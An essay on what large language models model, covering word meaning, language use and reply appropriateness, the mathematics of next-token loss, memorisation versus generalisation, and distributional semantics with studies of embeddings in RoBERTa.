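# What Language Models Model: Word Meaning, Language Use, or the Appropriateness of Replies

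## What does it mean to say that a language model models something?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to assign probabilities to what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are each built around one. People who agree on how engineers build LLMs still disagree about what LLMs are models of. Some say they model the meanings of words, and others say they model the way people use language. A third group, thinking of chatbots, says they model which replies people on average find appropriate. To judge these answers, we need to know what an LLM computes, which of several systems the word "model" refers to, and what makes one thing a model of another.

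An LLM works on tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. It takes in a sequence of tokens and outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In an example from *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022), the text so far is "Twinkle twinkle" and the most likely continuation is "little star". Software around the network picks one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and feeds the longer text back in. A reply of several paragraphs takes hundreds of these rounds. Because each round involves a random choice, the same prompt can lead to different replies.

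### Corpus, base model, reward model, chatbot

An LLM learns from a body of text called its corpus. A base model is trained only on the corpus, to give higher probability to the token that came next. Linguists often prefer to study base models. In his lecture *What can language models tell us about language?*, Futrell (2026) limits himself to base models, preferably ones small enough to run on a laptop, and distinguishes them from commercial systems like ChatGPT.

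When given a question, a base model continues the text the way similar texts tend to continue, which may or may not be with an answer. Shanahan describes a simple remedy, in which developers put a hidden script before the user's question. In the script, a person asks a knowledgeable machine questions and gets good answers, so the most likely next line is another good answer.

A chatbot goes further than a script, because its developers have trained the base model again. Nissim (2026), in *Language, Language Models, and What We're Talking About*, describes the usual sequence. Developers train the model on the corpus, then on examples of instructions with suitable responses, and finally use people's judgements of replies to make some replies more likely than others. This last step, human feedback training (often called RLHF), commonly relies on another network, the reward model, which scores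 replies rather than writing them. It learns from people's comparisons between replies to estimate how much they would like a new one. Nissim adds that current systems also use tools and learn from outcomes that no human has to judge, such as whether code runs.

"The model" in a sentence about ChatGPT may mean the base model, the reward model or the whole product. Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt (2026), in *Counting (on) large language models*, complain that much of the literature takes for granted what counts as one language model and has no framework for counting them. The complaint is fair, and it matters here because an answer that is right about a base model can be wrong about the chatbot that developers make from it.

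### What scientists ask of a model

Philosophers of science have spent decades studying what models are, mostly with a focus on physics and biology. Ladyman and Nefdt (2026), in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, apply this work to LLMs. They start from points they consider widely accepted and use the Newtonian model of the planet Mercury as their worked example.

The model's target, the thing in the world it represents, is Mercury's motion around the Sun. The model is idealised, since it treats both bodies as points. It is also partial, since it leaves out Mercury's magnetic field, so studying how the planet interacts with the solar wind requires a different model. It includes the force of gravity but doesn't explain how gravity gets from one place to another. Astronomers found in the nineteenth century that it is slightly wrong about the orbit, but it remained a good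 model. It also has features that represent nothing, which Ladyman and Nefdt call surplus structure. For example, the equations put the Sun at rest in a fixed space, but people can use them without believing that the real Sun is at rest.

A model can succeed without representing causes. The best Earth-centred astronomy gave the positions of the planets to several significant figures, although it put the wrong body in the middle and used circles upon circles that correspond to nothing in the sky. Ladyman and Nefdt count it as a successful model of those positions because it captured some of what they call modal structure, meaning regularities that hold even for cases nobody has yet observed, and so cover what could happen as well as what did. Kepler's Sun-centred model captured more. The orbits it gives Mercury and Venus imply that both planets must show a full set of phases, as the Moon does.

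In *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, Suzuki and Sugawara (2026) report that Kodner and colleagues use the same comparison with Ptolemy's astronomy to criticize LLMs, saying that they predict but explain nothing. The two camps largely agree about the networks but disagree about whether a model has to provide an explanation. A reader can therefore accept that LLMs are models of something and still agree with Kodner and colleagues that they leave the causes unexplained.

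Grindrod (2024), in *Modelling Language*, uses a scheme from the philosopher Michael Weisberg to assess how well a model fits its target. The model's user must decide which parts of the model stand for which parts of the target, and how much of the target the model is meant to cover. The user also needs two standards of success. The first is how closely the model's outputs must match what the target does, and the second is whether the model must produce those outputs in the same way as the target. Earth-centred astronomy, for example, does well by the first standard but badly by the second.

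This scheme is hard to apply to an LLM. The builder of an ordinary model decides beforehand what each part stands for, but nobody did this for the billions of numbers inside an LLM, so researchers have to find out afterwards, if they can. Grindrod accepts that most of this work remains to be done, but he thinks researchers can do it bit by bit, using tools for inspecting networks together with tests of linguistic ability.

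The scheme also allows one network to have several targets, depending on what someone uses it for. Part of the dispute over LLMs is about targets. Grindrod's target is a public language, the conventions that a community shares. *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025), a commentary hostile to such work, takes human language to be a computational system inside the mind that grows with very little input. It concludes that LLMs are useless for understanding this system because they analyse strings of words. Grindrod and the commentary could both be right about their own targets.

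### A graded verdict

Ladyman and Nefdt judge LLMs differently depending on what the LLMs are taken to model. They call LLMs good models of their training corpora because the networks predict missing and next words in that text very well, and predictive success is enough to count as a model in the modest sense.

The two philosophers call LLMs decent models of how language can be learned under idealised conditions. In 1967, E. Mark Gold proved that for some classes of languages, a learner who only ever sees sentences of the language cannot be sure of settling on the right one, however many sentences arrive. Many linguists took this as support for inborn knowledge of grammar, although the theorem's assumptions about learning fit real children poorly. LLMs produce fluent text without strong built-in assumptions about grammar, which makes inborn knowledge of it look less necessary. Suzuki and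 Sugawara would call this a how-possibly explanation, which shows how something could come about and so counts against the claim that it could not. It does not show that children learn that way. Meta trained its Llama 2 models on two trillion tokens, far more than anybody hears in a lifetime, and a child also sees and touches the things that people talk about.

On language itself, Ladyman and Nefdt suggest "cautious optimism". They look for signs that LLMs track features most linguists agree on: the nesting of phrases within phrases, the way the meaning of a sentence depends on its parts, and what speakers imply. The evidence is uneven. They cite a 2016 experiment by Linzen and colleagues in which a network had to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural. It was right 99 per cent of the time, and 82 per cent with up to four misleading nouns between subject and verb. But the researchers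 had trained the network on this task, so the result shows that a network can learn agreement from examples, but not whether it would learn agreement by predicting text. Tests of whether chatbots can follow another person's false beliefs have a different weakness, because they may well be on the internet and hence in the corpus. Ladyman and Nefdt place LLMs somewhere between Ptolemy and Kepler, a more favourable use of Ptolemy than Kodner's.

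### Should one say "corpus model"?

Veres (2021), in *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language*, would stop at the first of those marks and rename the models to match. His main argument concerns computer code. LLMs of the time already wrote code with few syntax errors. GPT-Neo, for example, made them in about 3 per cent of its solutions to a set of introductory problems. Programming languages are designed to have exact grammars. If a network can imitate a system that certainly has rules, then its success with English is no evidence that English lacks them.

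Veres then argues for the name "corpus model." The network learns only from its data, he says, so it models the character of those data. Its performance changes with the mix of texts. Developers get better results when they filter web pages for quality, but they rarely say what quality is. Veres counted 33 uses of "high-quality" in the paper that introduced one well-known corpus, but found no definition. In practice the standard is often resemblance to Wikipedia, and he suspects that this brings in grammatical correctness without acknowledgment, among people who claim to study language as it is really used. The name would also make bias unsurprising, because in his view a collection of what people wrote can hardly avoid bias, though a language itself cannot be biased.

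Ladyman and Nefdt reply that these systems no longer learn only from the corpus. Human feedback changes them after they are trained on it, and retrieval, in which a system looks up documents while it composes an answer, lets the present state of the world affect that answer.

This works better for chatbots than for base models, which by definition have had no feedback. Even for chatbots, Veres could reply with Shanahan's suggestion that we think of a network after feedback as equivalent to one whose corpus also contained a great many texts by the people who gave the feedback. If that is right, the network still models a corpus, though a larger and odder one. Retrieval is harder to explain this way, since a page that went online this morning was not in any training data. But in that case the whole system uses text from outside the corpus, and the network inside it is unchanged.

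The better reply, to my mind the one that reaches base models too, rests on what a corpus is.

Ladyman and Nefdt point out that a training corpus is a sample of the far larger body of what people have said and written, and that a network models that larger body to the extent that it also predicts text from outside its corpus. Grindrod adds that a perfect model of the corpus would reproduce its training text and do badly on anything new. Engineers call this overfitting and take steps to prevent it.

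Veres's term is still a fair criticism when the sample is poor. Nissim asks whether the LLMs that researchers present as Italian are really models of Italian. Several of the systems she examines start from a base model in the Llama family, and only about 0.11 per cent of Llama 2's training text was Italian. These systems add instructions machine-translated from English, including an anagram exercise whose words are no longer anagrams in Italian.

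### Three answers and an invented lake

The candidates can now be put more exactly.

- **Word meaning:** an LLM models what words mean, in that relations among its internal representations match relations of meaning among expressions, such as the one by which "car" implies "vehicle".
- **Language use:** an LLM models what people do with words, in that the probabilities it gives to continuations match how often people in a given situation go on in those ways.
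- **Appropriateness:** a chatbot models how fitting replies are, in that the replies it makes likely are the ones that people, on average, would judge fitting in the context.

Views similar to all three answers appear in the literature. Grindrod quotes the linguist Magnus Sahlgren, who held in 2008 that models built from the distribution of words capture meanings, though only "the meanings that are in the text". Durt, Froese and Fuchs, in *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*, hold that LLMs model the statistical contours of use. Borchmann (2025), in *Language Models Model Language*, goes further. He follows the linguist Witold Mańczak in defining language as the totality of what people say and write, so for him a model of use is a model of language. Shanahan comes close to the appropriateness answer when he describes a chatbot as giving the likely words that users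 and raters would most approve of, but he regards the result as a slightly skewed model of use.

An invented case shows where the answers differ. Suppose that most people in a country called Varland wrongly believe that Lake Orrin is its deepest lake. A survey found that Lake Tesk is deeper, and a few specialist pages report this, but nine in ten sentences on the subject in the corpus name Orrin. The prompt is "The deepest lake in Varland is".

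If the system models word meaning, the next words should name a lake, not a river or a finance minister. If it names Orrin, it should also treat "Lake Tesk is deeper than Lake Orrin" as a contradiction. But we can't predict from this which lake it will name, because "deepest" means the same whichever lake is deeper. If we counted everything people say about Orrin as part of the meaning of "Orrin", we could make a definite prediction, but it would be the same one we would make if the system modeled language use.

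If the system models use, it should name Orrin about nine times in ten and Tesk about one time in ten, but these rates should change with the context. If the prompt begins with "Contrary to popular belief", Tesk becomes the more likely answer, because people who begin that way go on to name the less popular candidate. For a similar reason, Shanahan warns against picturing an LLM as the average person in the street. The distribution comes from an enormous population that includes experts, and the right prompt can elicit answers like theirs.

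If the system models appropriateness, its replies depend on who judges them. Raters who share the belief and never check it will reward "Lake Orrin", and the proportion of such replies may rise from nine in ten to nearly all. Raters told to look things up will reward something like "Many people think it is Lake Orrin, but Lake Tesk is deeper", a sentence that may hardly ever appear in the corpus. Shanahan gives a similar example, also invented, about a divisive politician named Boris Frump. A base model completes "Boris Frump is a" with high praise and crude insults equally often. After feedback from raters told to favour neutrality, it produces "a well-known politician".

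This suggests an experiment that varies the corpus and the raters' instructions one at a time. If the use answer is right, changing the share of sentences that name Orrin should change a base model's output. If the appropriateness answer is right, changing the raters' instructions should change the chatbot's output. Truth is not the target on any of the three answers. A chatbot that searched the web and found the survey might well name Tesk, but none of the three answers describes how the survey would affect its reply.

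### Modelling meaning and having it

A model can lack properties of the thing it models. The Newtonian model of Mercury, for example, has no mass. Similarly, a network could model the meanings of words without understanding them or meaning anything by the words it outputs. Something can also have a meaning without being a model of meaning, as a road sign does. We therefore can't settle whether an LLM means or understands anything just by showing that its internal states mirror relations between words, or settle how well it models meaning just by arguing that it understands nothing.

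Durt and colleagues hold this combination of views. They argue that much of what words mean shows in how people use them, and that this use leaves patterns in text. They conclude that a network that models these patterns also models part of the meaning, with distortions. They think we can explain why its output makes sense to readers without crediting it with understanding. Shanahan similarly distinguishes containing a fact from knowing it. Nobody thinks an encyclopaedia knows that Burundi lies south of Rwanda, even though it contains that fact.

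Four kinds of evidence can help settle what an LLM models, but none is reliable on its own. From the training objective, the quantity that training increases or decreases, we can infer what the network had to get good at, but not what it had to learn along the way. The training data limits what it could have learned, though the same corpus records word meanings, habits of use and a good deal of politeness. Internal states are the most direct evidence of whether the network's workings match the target, but they are hard to interpret. Ladyman and Nefdt quote a study of the language model BERT in which no single component matched the grammatical structure of sentences overall, although some specialised in particular grammatical relations. Behaviour is the easiest to observe, but it is also where people most often forget to ask whether the system is a base model or a chatbot.

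## What does predicting the next token teach a model?

Developers train a base model by gradually adjusting its parameters to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which depends only on how much probability the model gave to each token that came next. The formula for this loss implies that the best predictions match how often people wrote each continuation. A well-informed person would sometimes answer differently.

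### The loss and its lowest value

Call the text so far the context, s. Let p(w | s) be the share of occurrences of s after which the token w comes next, and let q(w | s) be the probability that the model gives to w. When w does come next, the loss is log₂ (1 / q(w | s)) bits. If the model gave w a probability of 1, the loss is zero. At a half it is one bit, at a quarter two bits, and if the model had ruled w out altogether it would be infinite. The average loss after s is

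L = Σ p(w | s) log₂ (1 / q(w | s)),

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. It splits into two parts:

L = Σ p log₂ (1 / p) + Σ p log₂ (p / q).

The sum that contains only p is the entropy of the text after s. It measures how unpredictable the text is, and no model can reduce it. The sum that contains q is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the text, which is the extra loss from q differing from p. It can't be negative, because ln x is at most x − 1 for any positive x. Substituting x = q / p shows that Σ p ln (q / p), the negative of the divergence, is at most zero and is zero only when q equals p for every token.

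The lowest possible loss is therefore the entropy of the text, and a model reaches it only by giving each token, in each context, a probability equal to its frequency in that context. Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, state this as a proposition but warn that no real network reaches this minimum. Data, training and the network itself are all limited. The network represents each context with far fewer numbers than there are tokens in the vocabulary, so even perfect training may match only certain weighted sums of the frequencies.

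We also can't tell from the loss how much a model could still improve. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out that a high loss on a word may mean that the model is poor or that the text was hard to predict, and the corpus alone isn't enough to determine which.

### Canberra, Sydney and the answer key

Suppose, using invented numbers, that "The capital of Australia is" is followed in the corpus by "Canberra" 82 per cent of the time, "Sydney" 12 per cent, and something else, such as "a planned city", 6 per cent. We treat "something else" as a single outcome to keep the calculations short.

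A model that gives exactly these probabilities has an average loss of 0.82 × 0.29 + 0.12 × 3.06 + 0.06 × 4.06, or about 0.85 bits per prediction, which is the entropy. A model that gives Canberra 98 per cent and the other two outcomes 1 per cent each has an average loss of about 1.22 bits, because its loss is 6.64 bits whenever the outcome isn't Canberra. Anyone who knows the capital of Australia would prefer the 98 per cent answer, but training pushes the model away from it and towards giving Sydney a 12 per cent chance.

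The robotics researcher Sergey Levine makes the same point about mathematics problems in the essay *Offline RL and Large Language Models*. A right answer is more likely than a wrong one, according to the essay, only because people typed the wrong one less often. *Truthful AI* (2021), written when GPT-3 was among the best models available, concluded from the same point that a larger GPT-3 would get better at its training objective and would therefore go on reproducing human falsehoods.

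But 82 per cent is an average over pages of every kind, and the loss is computed separately for each context. If the same words appear in an exam answer key, where 98 per cent of the continuations are Canberra and the other two outcomes have 1 per cent each, the confident answer has the lower expected loss.

| Context | Loss for answering 82 / 12 / 6 | Loss for answering 98 / 1 / 1 |
|---|---|---|
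| "The capital of Australia is", on any page | 0.85 bits | 1.22 bits |
| The same words in an exam answer key | 0.35 bits | 0.16 bits |

The best model gives both answers, each where the writer is likely to give it. This is why, in Levine's example, a programmer can get better code by starting the prompt with "I am an expert Python coder". It also limits the argument in *Truthful AI*. A larger model should indeed be better at reproducing errors where the writer is likely to make them, but it should also be better at telling an answer key from a careless blog post. How models pick up such signs of who is writing is a question about language use, which a later section covers.

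Which token a system prints also depends on how it uses the probabilities. Software that always takes the most probable token would print "Canberra" in both contexts, whereas software that samples would print "Sydney" about one time in eight in the first context.

### When the corpus does not fit

A five-word context may occur thousands of times in the corpus, but a context of five hundred words usually occurs only once, so the token that follows it has a frequency of 100 per cent. A network with unlimited memory could therefore bring its training loss close to zero by looking up each next token, an extreme case of overfitting. Saunshi and colleagues avoid this problem by defining p as the true distribution of the text, but developers have only the corpus to train on. Training loss can fall because the network stores text, because it finds regularities that carry over to new text, or both.

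Whether a model memorizes its training text or learns regularities from it depends partly on the model's size. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much transformers, the type of network behind most LLMs, can store. They trained the networks on random strings of tokens. Such strings contain no regularities, so a network can predict them better than chance only by storing them. The networks stored about 3.6 bits per parameter, or adjustable number in the network.

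Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 7 terabytes of text. If the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter holds at that size, the model can store about 3.6 gigabytes, which is one two-thousandth of the size of its training text, or about 0.002 bits per token. Even if the text were compressed tenfold, it would be about two hundred times too big to store. When the researchers trained networks on real text instead of random strings, they found that the networks memorised until they were full. With larger datasets, the networks held less information about particular passages and more about patterns they could reuse.

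Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, bases an argument about meaning on this shortage of memory. He compares training to the cloze test, introduced by the psychologist Wilson Taylor in 1953, in which pupils fill in a missing word. One of his examples is a line from a Shakespeare sonnet, "Look in thy mirror and tell the face thou ____". Readers who remember the poem write "viewest", while others have to work out what would fit, presumably a verb, in the form that goes with "thou", for something one does to a face in a mirror. LLMs can memorise only a small part of their training text, so they must mostly guess too, and "such guessing requires semantics". By semantics he means here the ability to understand a text in relation to other text, not to the world outside it.

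An LLM starts from random numbers, which have an astronomical number of possible settings. His argument requires only that some of these settings amount to semantic understanding, and that a network that happens to reach one will predict better. He doesn't suppose that the network aims to learn semantics.

A network with room for only one two-thousandth of its corpus cannot memorize all of it, but may well have room for Shakespeare's sonnets. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares a model that has seen the test questions to a student who found the answer key on the internet. Correctly predicting "viewest" is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned more than the text of the poem. A newly written sentence is a much better test.

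Limited memory is not the only reason networks generalise. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers to divide whole numbers modulo a prime, which is arithmetic on a clock face with a prime number of hours. They trained the networks on half of the possible problems and tested them on the other half. Many networks had an estimated capacity well above what storing the training answers would have taken, yet they solved the unseen problems as soon as they had learned the training ones, instead of memorising first.

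Song and Ye explain this as a race between memorising and generalising. They timed how long each network took to memorise an equal amount of random data and how long it took to generalise on the division problems. Smaller networks memorised more slowly, so the general solution came first. In larger networks, which memorised faster, it tended to come later. This weakens Søgaard's reason but somewhat supports his conclusion, since it gives networks a second way to learn regularities that carry over. The result may not apply to English, though, because English, unlike clock arithmetic, has no single rule that gets every answer right.

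### Does good guessing require semantics?

The argument so far shows that an LLM must have found regularities that hold in new text. Some of these come from grammar, and others come from facts, since people mention Canberra in connection with parliament more often than with the opera house. Relations of meaning also produce regularities. After "She bought a car, so she now owns a", "vehicle" is more likely than "vegetable", and a network that had learned the relation between "car" and "vehicle" could use it in thousands of sentences it had never seen.

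Søgaard's argument depends on the stronger claim that it is impossible, or at least very hard, to guess well without such relations. One of his own examples casts doubt on that claim. Two networks both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", but one relies on the link between slamming and doors, and the other on a link between Benny and doors. He uses the example to argue that causal contact with text is not enough for understanding, but it also shows that a network can guess correctly by relying on the wrong link.

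Søgaard could answer that more text will solve this problem, but that seems only partly right. Once the corpus has Anna slamming doors and Benny eating soup, relying on Benny as a cue makes the model's predictions worse. More text therefore removes the associations that often fail, but leaves those that accompany meaning nearly everywhere. Søgaard grants that such associations can be hard to tell apart from meaning, since a network that distinguishes verbs from nouns may look very much like one that distinguishes processes from things.

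Saunshi and colleagues observe that ":)" is more likely than ":(" after a favourable film review, so anyone who had the true frequencies could sort reviews by comparing the two. They prove more generally that if a weighted sum of the true next-word frequencies solves a classification task, a similar sum of a model's probabilities solves it too, with an added error that grows no faster than the square root of the model's excess loss. Predicting well therefore guarantees that the model's output carries information about whether the reviewer liked the film. The theorem doesn't show how the network obtains that information. Counting words that correlate with praise, like "delightful", would often work, but it could mislead when the reviewer was describing something other than the film, such as the popcorn.

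An experiment on simulated planets gives a strong reason not to infer from a model's accurate predictions that it has learned the structure behind them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on orbits simulated with Newton's laws. It predicted planets' paths accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen, so it had not merely memorised its training data. The researchers then trained it further on a small set of examples to output the gravitational force on a planet. This should have been easy if the network had been using something like Newtonian mechanics, but its force predictions were poor. When the researchers looked for a formula that fitted those predictions, they got a nonsensical law of gravity, and a different one for different sets of solar systems.

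Networks that predicted legal moves in the board game Othello showed a similar pattern. They tended to treat positions as alike when the same moves were legal, even if the boards differed. In general, distinguishing two situations reduces the loss on the next token only if different tokens tend to follow them. A network can therefore treat two boards with the same legal moves as the same without increasing its loss on the next move.

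This weakens Søgaard's argument by refuting the general principle that anything that predicts new cases well must have the structure that produced them. But word meaning may be easier for a network to learn than gravity, because people constantly write things like "cars and other vehicles", whereas a list of planetary positions contains no forces. Søgaard also defines inferential meaning as relations between pieces of text, so a correlate that reproduced these relations in every new text, including odd ones, would be hard to distinguish from inferential meaning itself. I would therefore replace "requires" with "rewards". Predicting a huge and varied corpus rewards a network for learning relations of meaning, but it also rewards anything else that works equally well, and we can't tell from the prediction score which the network has learned.

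Comparing models' scores with people's doesn't show what the models learned either, because people can understand every word of a text and still be worse at predicting its next token. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) cites a 2022 finding that language models beat humans at this task on web text, and adds that the models may have won because they store more general knowledge.

### What a question to a base model asks

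Given "The first person to walk on the Moon was", an LLM may well continue with "Neil Armstrong". In Shanahan's view, we have really asked it which words are most likely to follow those words, given the statistics of the public corpus. The same goes for "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to", which leads to "the Shire". The model does the same thing in both cases, even though Armstrong's walk is a fact about the world and Frodo's return is a fact about a novel.

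This is right for the output of a base model, and it matters for how we read the Canberra example. The 12 per cent that the model gives Sydney is an estimate of how often people write "Sydney" there, not a doubt about Australia, and a perfectly informed predictor would give the same figure. Shanahan uses the nursery rhyme to support his distinction between containing a fact and knowing it. If knowing which word comes next were the same as knowing a fact, someone who knew that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" would know *that* twinkle twinkle little, which makes no sense.

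He then goes further, writing that the mechanisms a base model uses to predict words, whatever they are, cannot in themselves be sensitive to whether the words are true. This is a claim about the network's internal workings, and the description of its task doesn't support it. Millière and Buckner call the general mistake the Redescription Fallacy. A critic describes a system in humble terms, such as next-token prediction or linear algebra, and concludes that it can't have some more impressive capacity. By the same reasoning, a piano couldn't produce harmony, because it is a collection of hammers striking strings. To make the argument work, the critic would have to show that no system that fits the humble description could have the capacity.

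Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, make a related complaint. If we may redescribe a chatbot's advice as next-token prediction, they argue, we could just as well say that it only crunches numbers. They also imagine one system that can answer questions about baseball and another that can give advice on baking. Both predict tokens, so token prediction alone can't explain why the baseball system is bad at telling you how to whisk an egg. This example does less damage to Shanahan's formula than it seems to, because the formula mentions the statistics of the corpus, and the baseball system's corpus was full of baseball. But the formula doesn't explain how a network gets from that corpus to a sensible answer to a baseball question nobody has asked before.

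Shanahan has since conceded much of this. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he denies that he ever meant to be a reductionist. He had written that many tasks that demand intelligence in humans can be "reduced to" next-token prediction, and now wishes he had written "cast as". He still resists using the word "belief" for a base model because he thinks belief belongs with behaviour. A person who wonders whether a pot is full of water can go and look, but a base model by itself does nothing. Even if he is right about the word, we can still ask whether something inside the network keeps track of what is true.

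Predicting the next token might teach a model to distinguish true sentences from false ones, because truth can be useful for predicting text. An answer key for an exam that nobody has sat yet will mostly contain correct answers, so a network that made this distinction would predict it better. The distinction could also help the network predict falsehoods, by separating the mistakes people tend to make from the facts they mostly get right. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested two methods that were supposed to read beliefs off the internal states of LLMs, and found that both failed to generalise in very basic ways. Yet they also reject the arguments that LLMs cannot have beliefs, and consider the question largely empirical. In the summary of their post about the paper, *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, they say that we should often expect systems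 to track the truth as a means to other goals.

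## What do language models represent about word meanings?

The idea that we can learn what words mean from where they occur is older than language models. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, traces it to the linguist Zellig Harris, who proposed in 1954 that words occurring in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings (the distributional hypothesis). Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, also cites J. R. Firth's 1957 work and gives a fuller version, in which words with dissimilar distributions should also differ in meaning and the corpus has to be representative of the language. If the hypothesis is right, a network could learn from text alone how "car" and "vehicle" are related.

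### Counting neighbours

Suppose we count how often four words occur near four others in a small corpus. The counts below are invented. The numbers in brackets are scores we will compute from the counts.

| | parked | road | soup | weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **car** | 16 (1) | 8 (0) | 4 (−1) | 4 (−1) |
| **vehicle** | 8 (0) | 16 (1) | 4 (−1) | 4 (−1) |
| **hot** | 4 (−1) | 4 (−1) | 16 (1) | 8 (0) |
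| **cold** | 4 (−1) | 4 (−1) | 8 (0) | 16 (1) |

Every row and every column adds up to 32, and there are 128 pairs in all. If the words fell at random, each pair would turn up 32 × 32 / 128 = 8 times. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, compares the real count with this chance count:

PMI(w, c) = log₂ ( #(w, c) × |D| / (#(w) × #(c)) ),

where # stands for a count, w for the word, c for its neighbour and |D| for the total number of pairs. "Car" occurs near "parked" twice as often as chance would have it, so the score is log₂ 2 = 1. It occurs near "soup" half as often, which gives −1.

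Each word now has a vector, a list of four scores. To compare two vectors, we multiply matching entries, add up the products and divide by the product of the vectors' lengths. The result, cosine similarity, is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. For "car" and "vehicle", the products add up to 2 and each length is √3, so the similarity is 2/3, or 0.67. For "car" and "hot", it is −0.67. Raw counts would have given 0.82 and 0.55, making "car" and "hot" look rather alike.

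"Hot" and "cold" also score 0.67. The method has sorted the words by topic correctly, but it gives a pair of opposites the same similarity score as a pair in which one word implies the other.

Word2vec, which Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013, does no counting. It is a small neural network that gives every word one vector and every neighbour another. In its most popular version, training mixes real pairs from the corpus with random pairs, and the network learns to tell them apart. In 2014 Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, proved that this amounts to approximating a table like the one above. If there are k random pairs for each real one, a given pair turns up #(w, c) times as a real pair and about k × #(w) × #(c) / |D| times as a random one. The best odds the network can give that the pair is real are the ratio of these two numbers. It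 computes its odds from the product of the two vectors, so training is at its optimum when

w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k.

The proof assumes vectors long enough to fit every cell of the table independently. Real vectors have a few hundred entries for a vocabulary of many thousands of words, so the network can't fit every cell exactly, and training allows larger errors on rare pairs than on common ones. Levy and Goldberg also know of no formal proof that words with similar contexts end up with similar vectors, although intuitively they should. A related training method approximates log P(w | c) − log k, where P(w | c) is how often the word w occurs given the context c, and log k is a constant. Next-token prediction also pushes a model towards this kind of frequency.

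### One word in two sentences

Word2vec gives "play" the same vector in "the children play" and "a theatrical play". An LLM also starts with one static embedding for each token in its vocabulary, but it then adjusts that embedding based on the other words in the text.

A transformer revises each word's embedding layer by layer. Each layer contains attention heads, and each head computes three shorter vectors from every embedding: a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query for "play" with the keys of the surrounding words and gives more weight to the values of words that match well. It then adds the weighted sum of the values to the embedding of "play". If "theatrical" matches well, the embedding of "play" gains information that it could not have gained from "children". A second part of the layer processes each word's embedding separately. The output of the last layer is a contextual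 embedding, which represents the word as used in this text. In a base model, only earlier words can contribute to this embedding, but models trained to fill in masked words can use words on both sides.

We can see this revision when a sentence misleads its reader. After "The old man", most people expect a verb, and if the sentence continues "the boats", they have to go back and read "man" as the verb. Storer and Zimmerman (2026), in *Contextual trajectory and incremental contextual displacement*, fed such "garden path" sentences to the language model RoBERTa-base one word at a time and recorded how far each token's embedding moved at every step. The embeddings showed a disruption around the point where the first reading fails. A classifier could tell these sentences from unambiguous versions by the sequence of movements, but not when the order was shuffled. Part of the disruption may just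 reflect how unexpected a word is, since garden path sentences use words in unlikely combinations. Still, the result fits the view that an LLM's representation of a word depends on the whole sentence.

### What the model stores for a word on its own

Static embeddings may have little to do with meaning. A few philosophers and psychologists have suggested that people need no fixed store of word meanings, because context supplies what a word contributes each time it is used. François Recanati calls this view meaning eliminativism. If LLMs worked this way, static embeddings would be placeholders, or hold only grammar and word form, and the later layers would introduce meaning. This is somewhat plausible because each word has only a short vector of its own, while the layers have many millions of parameters.

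Grindrod and Grindrod (2025), in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, tested the idea on RoBERTa-base. They used k-means clustering to divide the static embeddings of all 50,265 tokens in its vocabulary, each a list of 768 numbers, into 200 groups. K-means places 200 centres, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its embeddings, and repeats the last two steps until the groups settle. The largest group had 1,524 tokens and the smallest had one.

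The two researchers then read through the clusters. They set aside 74 that held only symbols and parts of words, or a few tokens belonging to one word. Some of the others followed spelling or grammar, such as capitalised words, adverbs in "-ly" and verbs in "-ing". But they list 67 of the remaining 126 as clear cases of grouping by meaning. For example, "vehicle" and "car" share a cluster with "laptop", "device" and "smartphone". Other clusters contain words for body parts, words for smell, and words about dividing things.

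Most of these groups are convincing, but the researchers chose the labels after seeing the words, and not every label fits. For example, the five most central words under "Commerce" are "transformation", "implementation", "reduction", "evaluation" and "inception", which look more like abstract nouns ending in "-tion" than words about trade.

Their second study relies less on such judgements. Psychologists have asked large numbers of people to rate words, and the researchers looked up these ratings for the tokens in each cluster. If the clusters were unrelated to a rating, each should contain roughly the same mix of high and low scores as the whole vocabulary. The researchers calculated how improbable each cluster's mix was and compared the result with those for 100,000 random sets of the same size.

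For example, the cluster around "horrible" and "disgusting" contains 340 words rated for valence, or pleasantness, on a scale that starts at 1. About 79 per cent of them scored below 4, compared with 18 per cent of all rated words. None of the 100,000 random sets had a mix nearly as lopsided.

| Attribute | What it measures | Tokens with a rating | Clusters with an improbable mix |
|---|---|---|---|
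| Valence | how pleasant the word is | 8,751 | 27 |
| Concreteness | how far it names something perceptible | 12,334 | 60 |
| Iconicity | how far its form resembles its meaning | 8,909 | 9 |
| Taboo | how far it is a swear word | 1,085 | 6 |
| Age of acquisition | the age at which people learn it | 10,574 | 36 |

73 clusters stood out on at least one attribute, and none on all five. Chance can hardly explain this, because the threshold was a probability of 0.00005, which would produce about 0.01 false alarms per attribute among 200 clusters. Grindrod and Grindrod discount two of the six results for taboo, which come from clusters with a single rated word, and one result for age of acquisition. They also doubt the iconicity result, which might reflect the number of syllables in a word. A cluster can also stand out on an attribute without being about it. The cluster that contains "medication"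 stands out on taboo, probably because it also includes words like "cancer" and "tumour".

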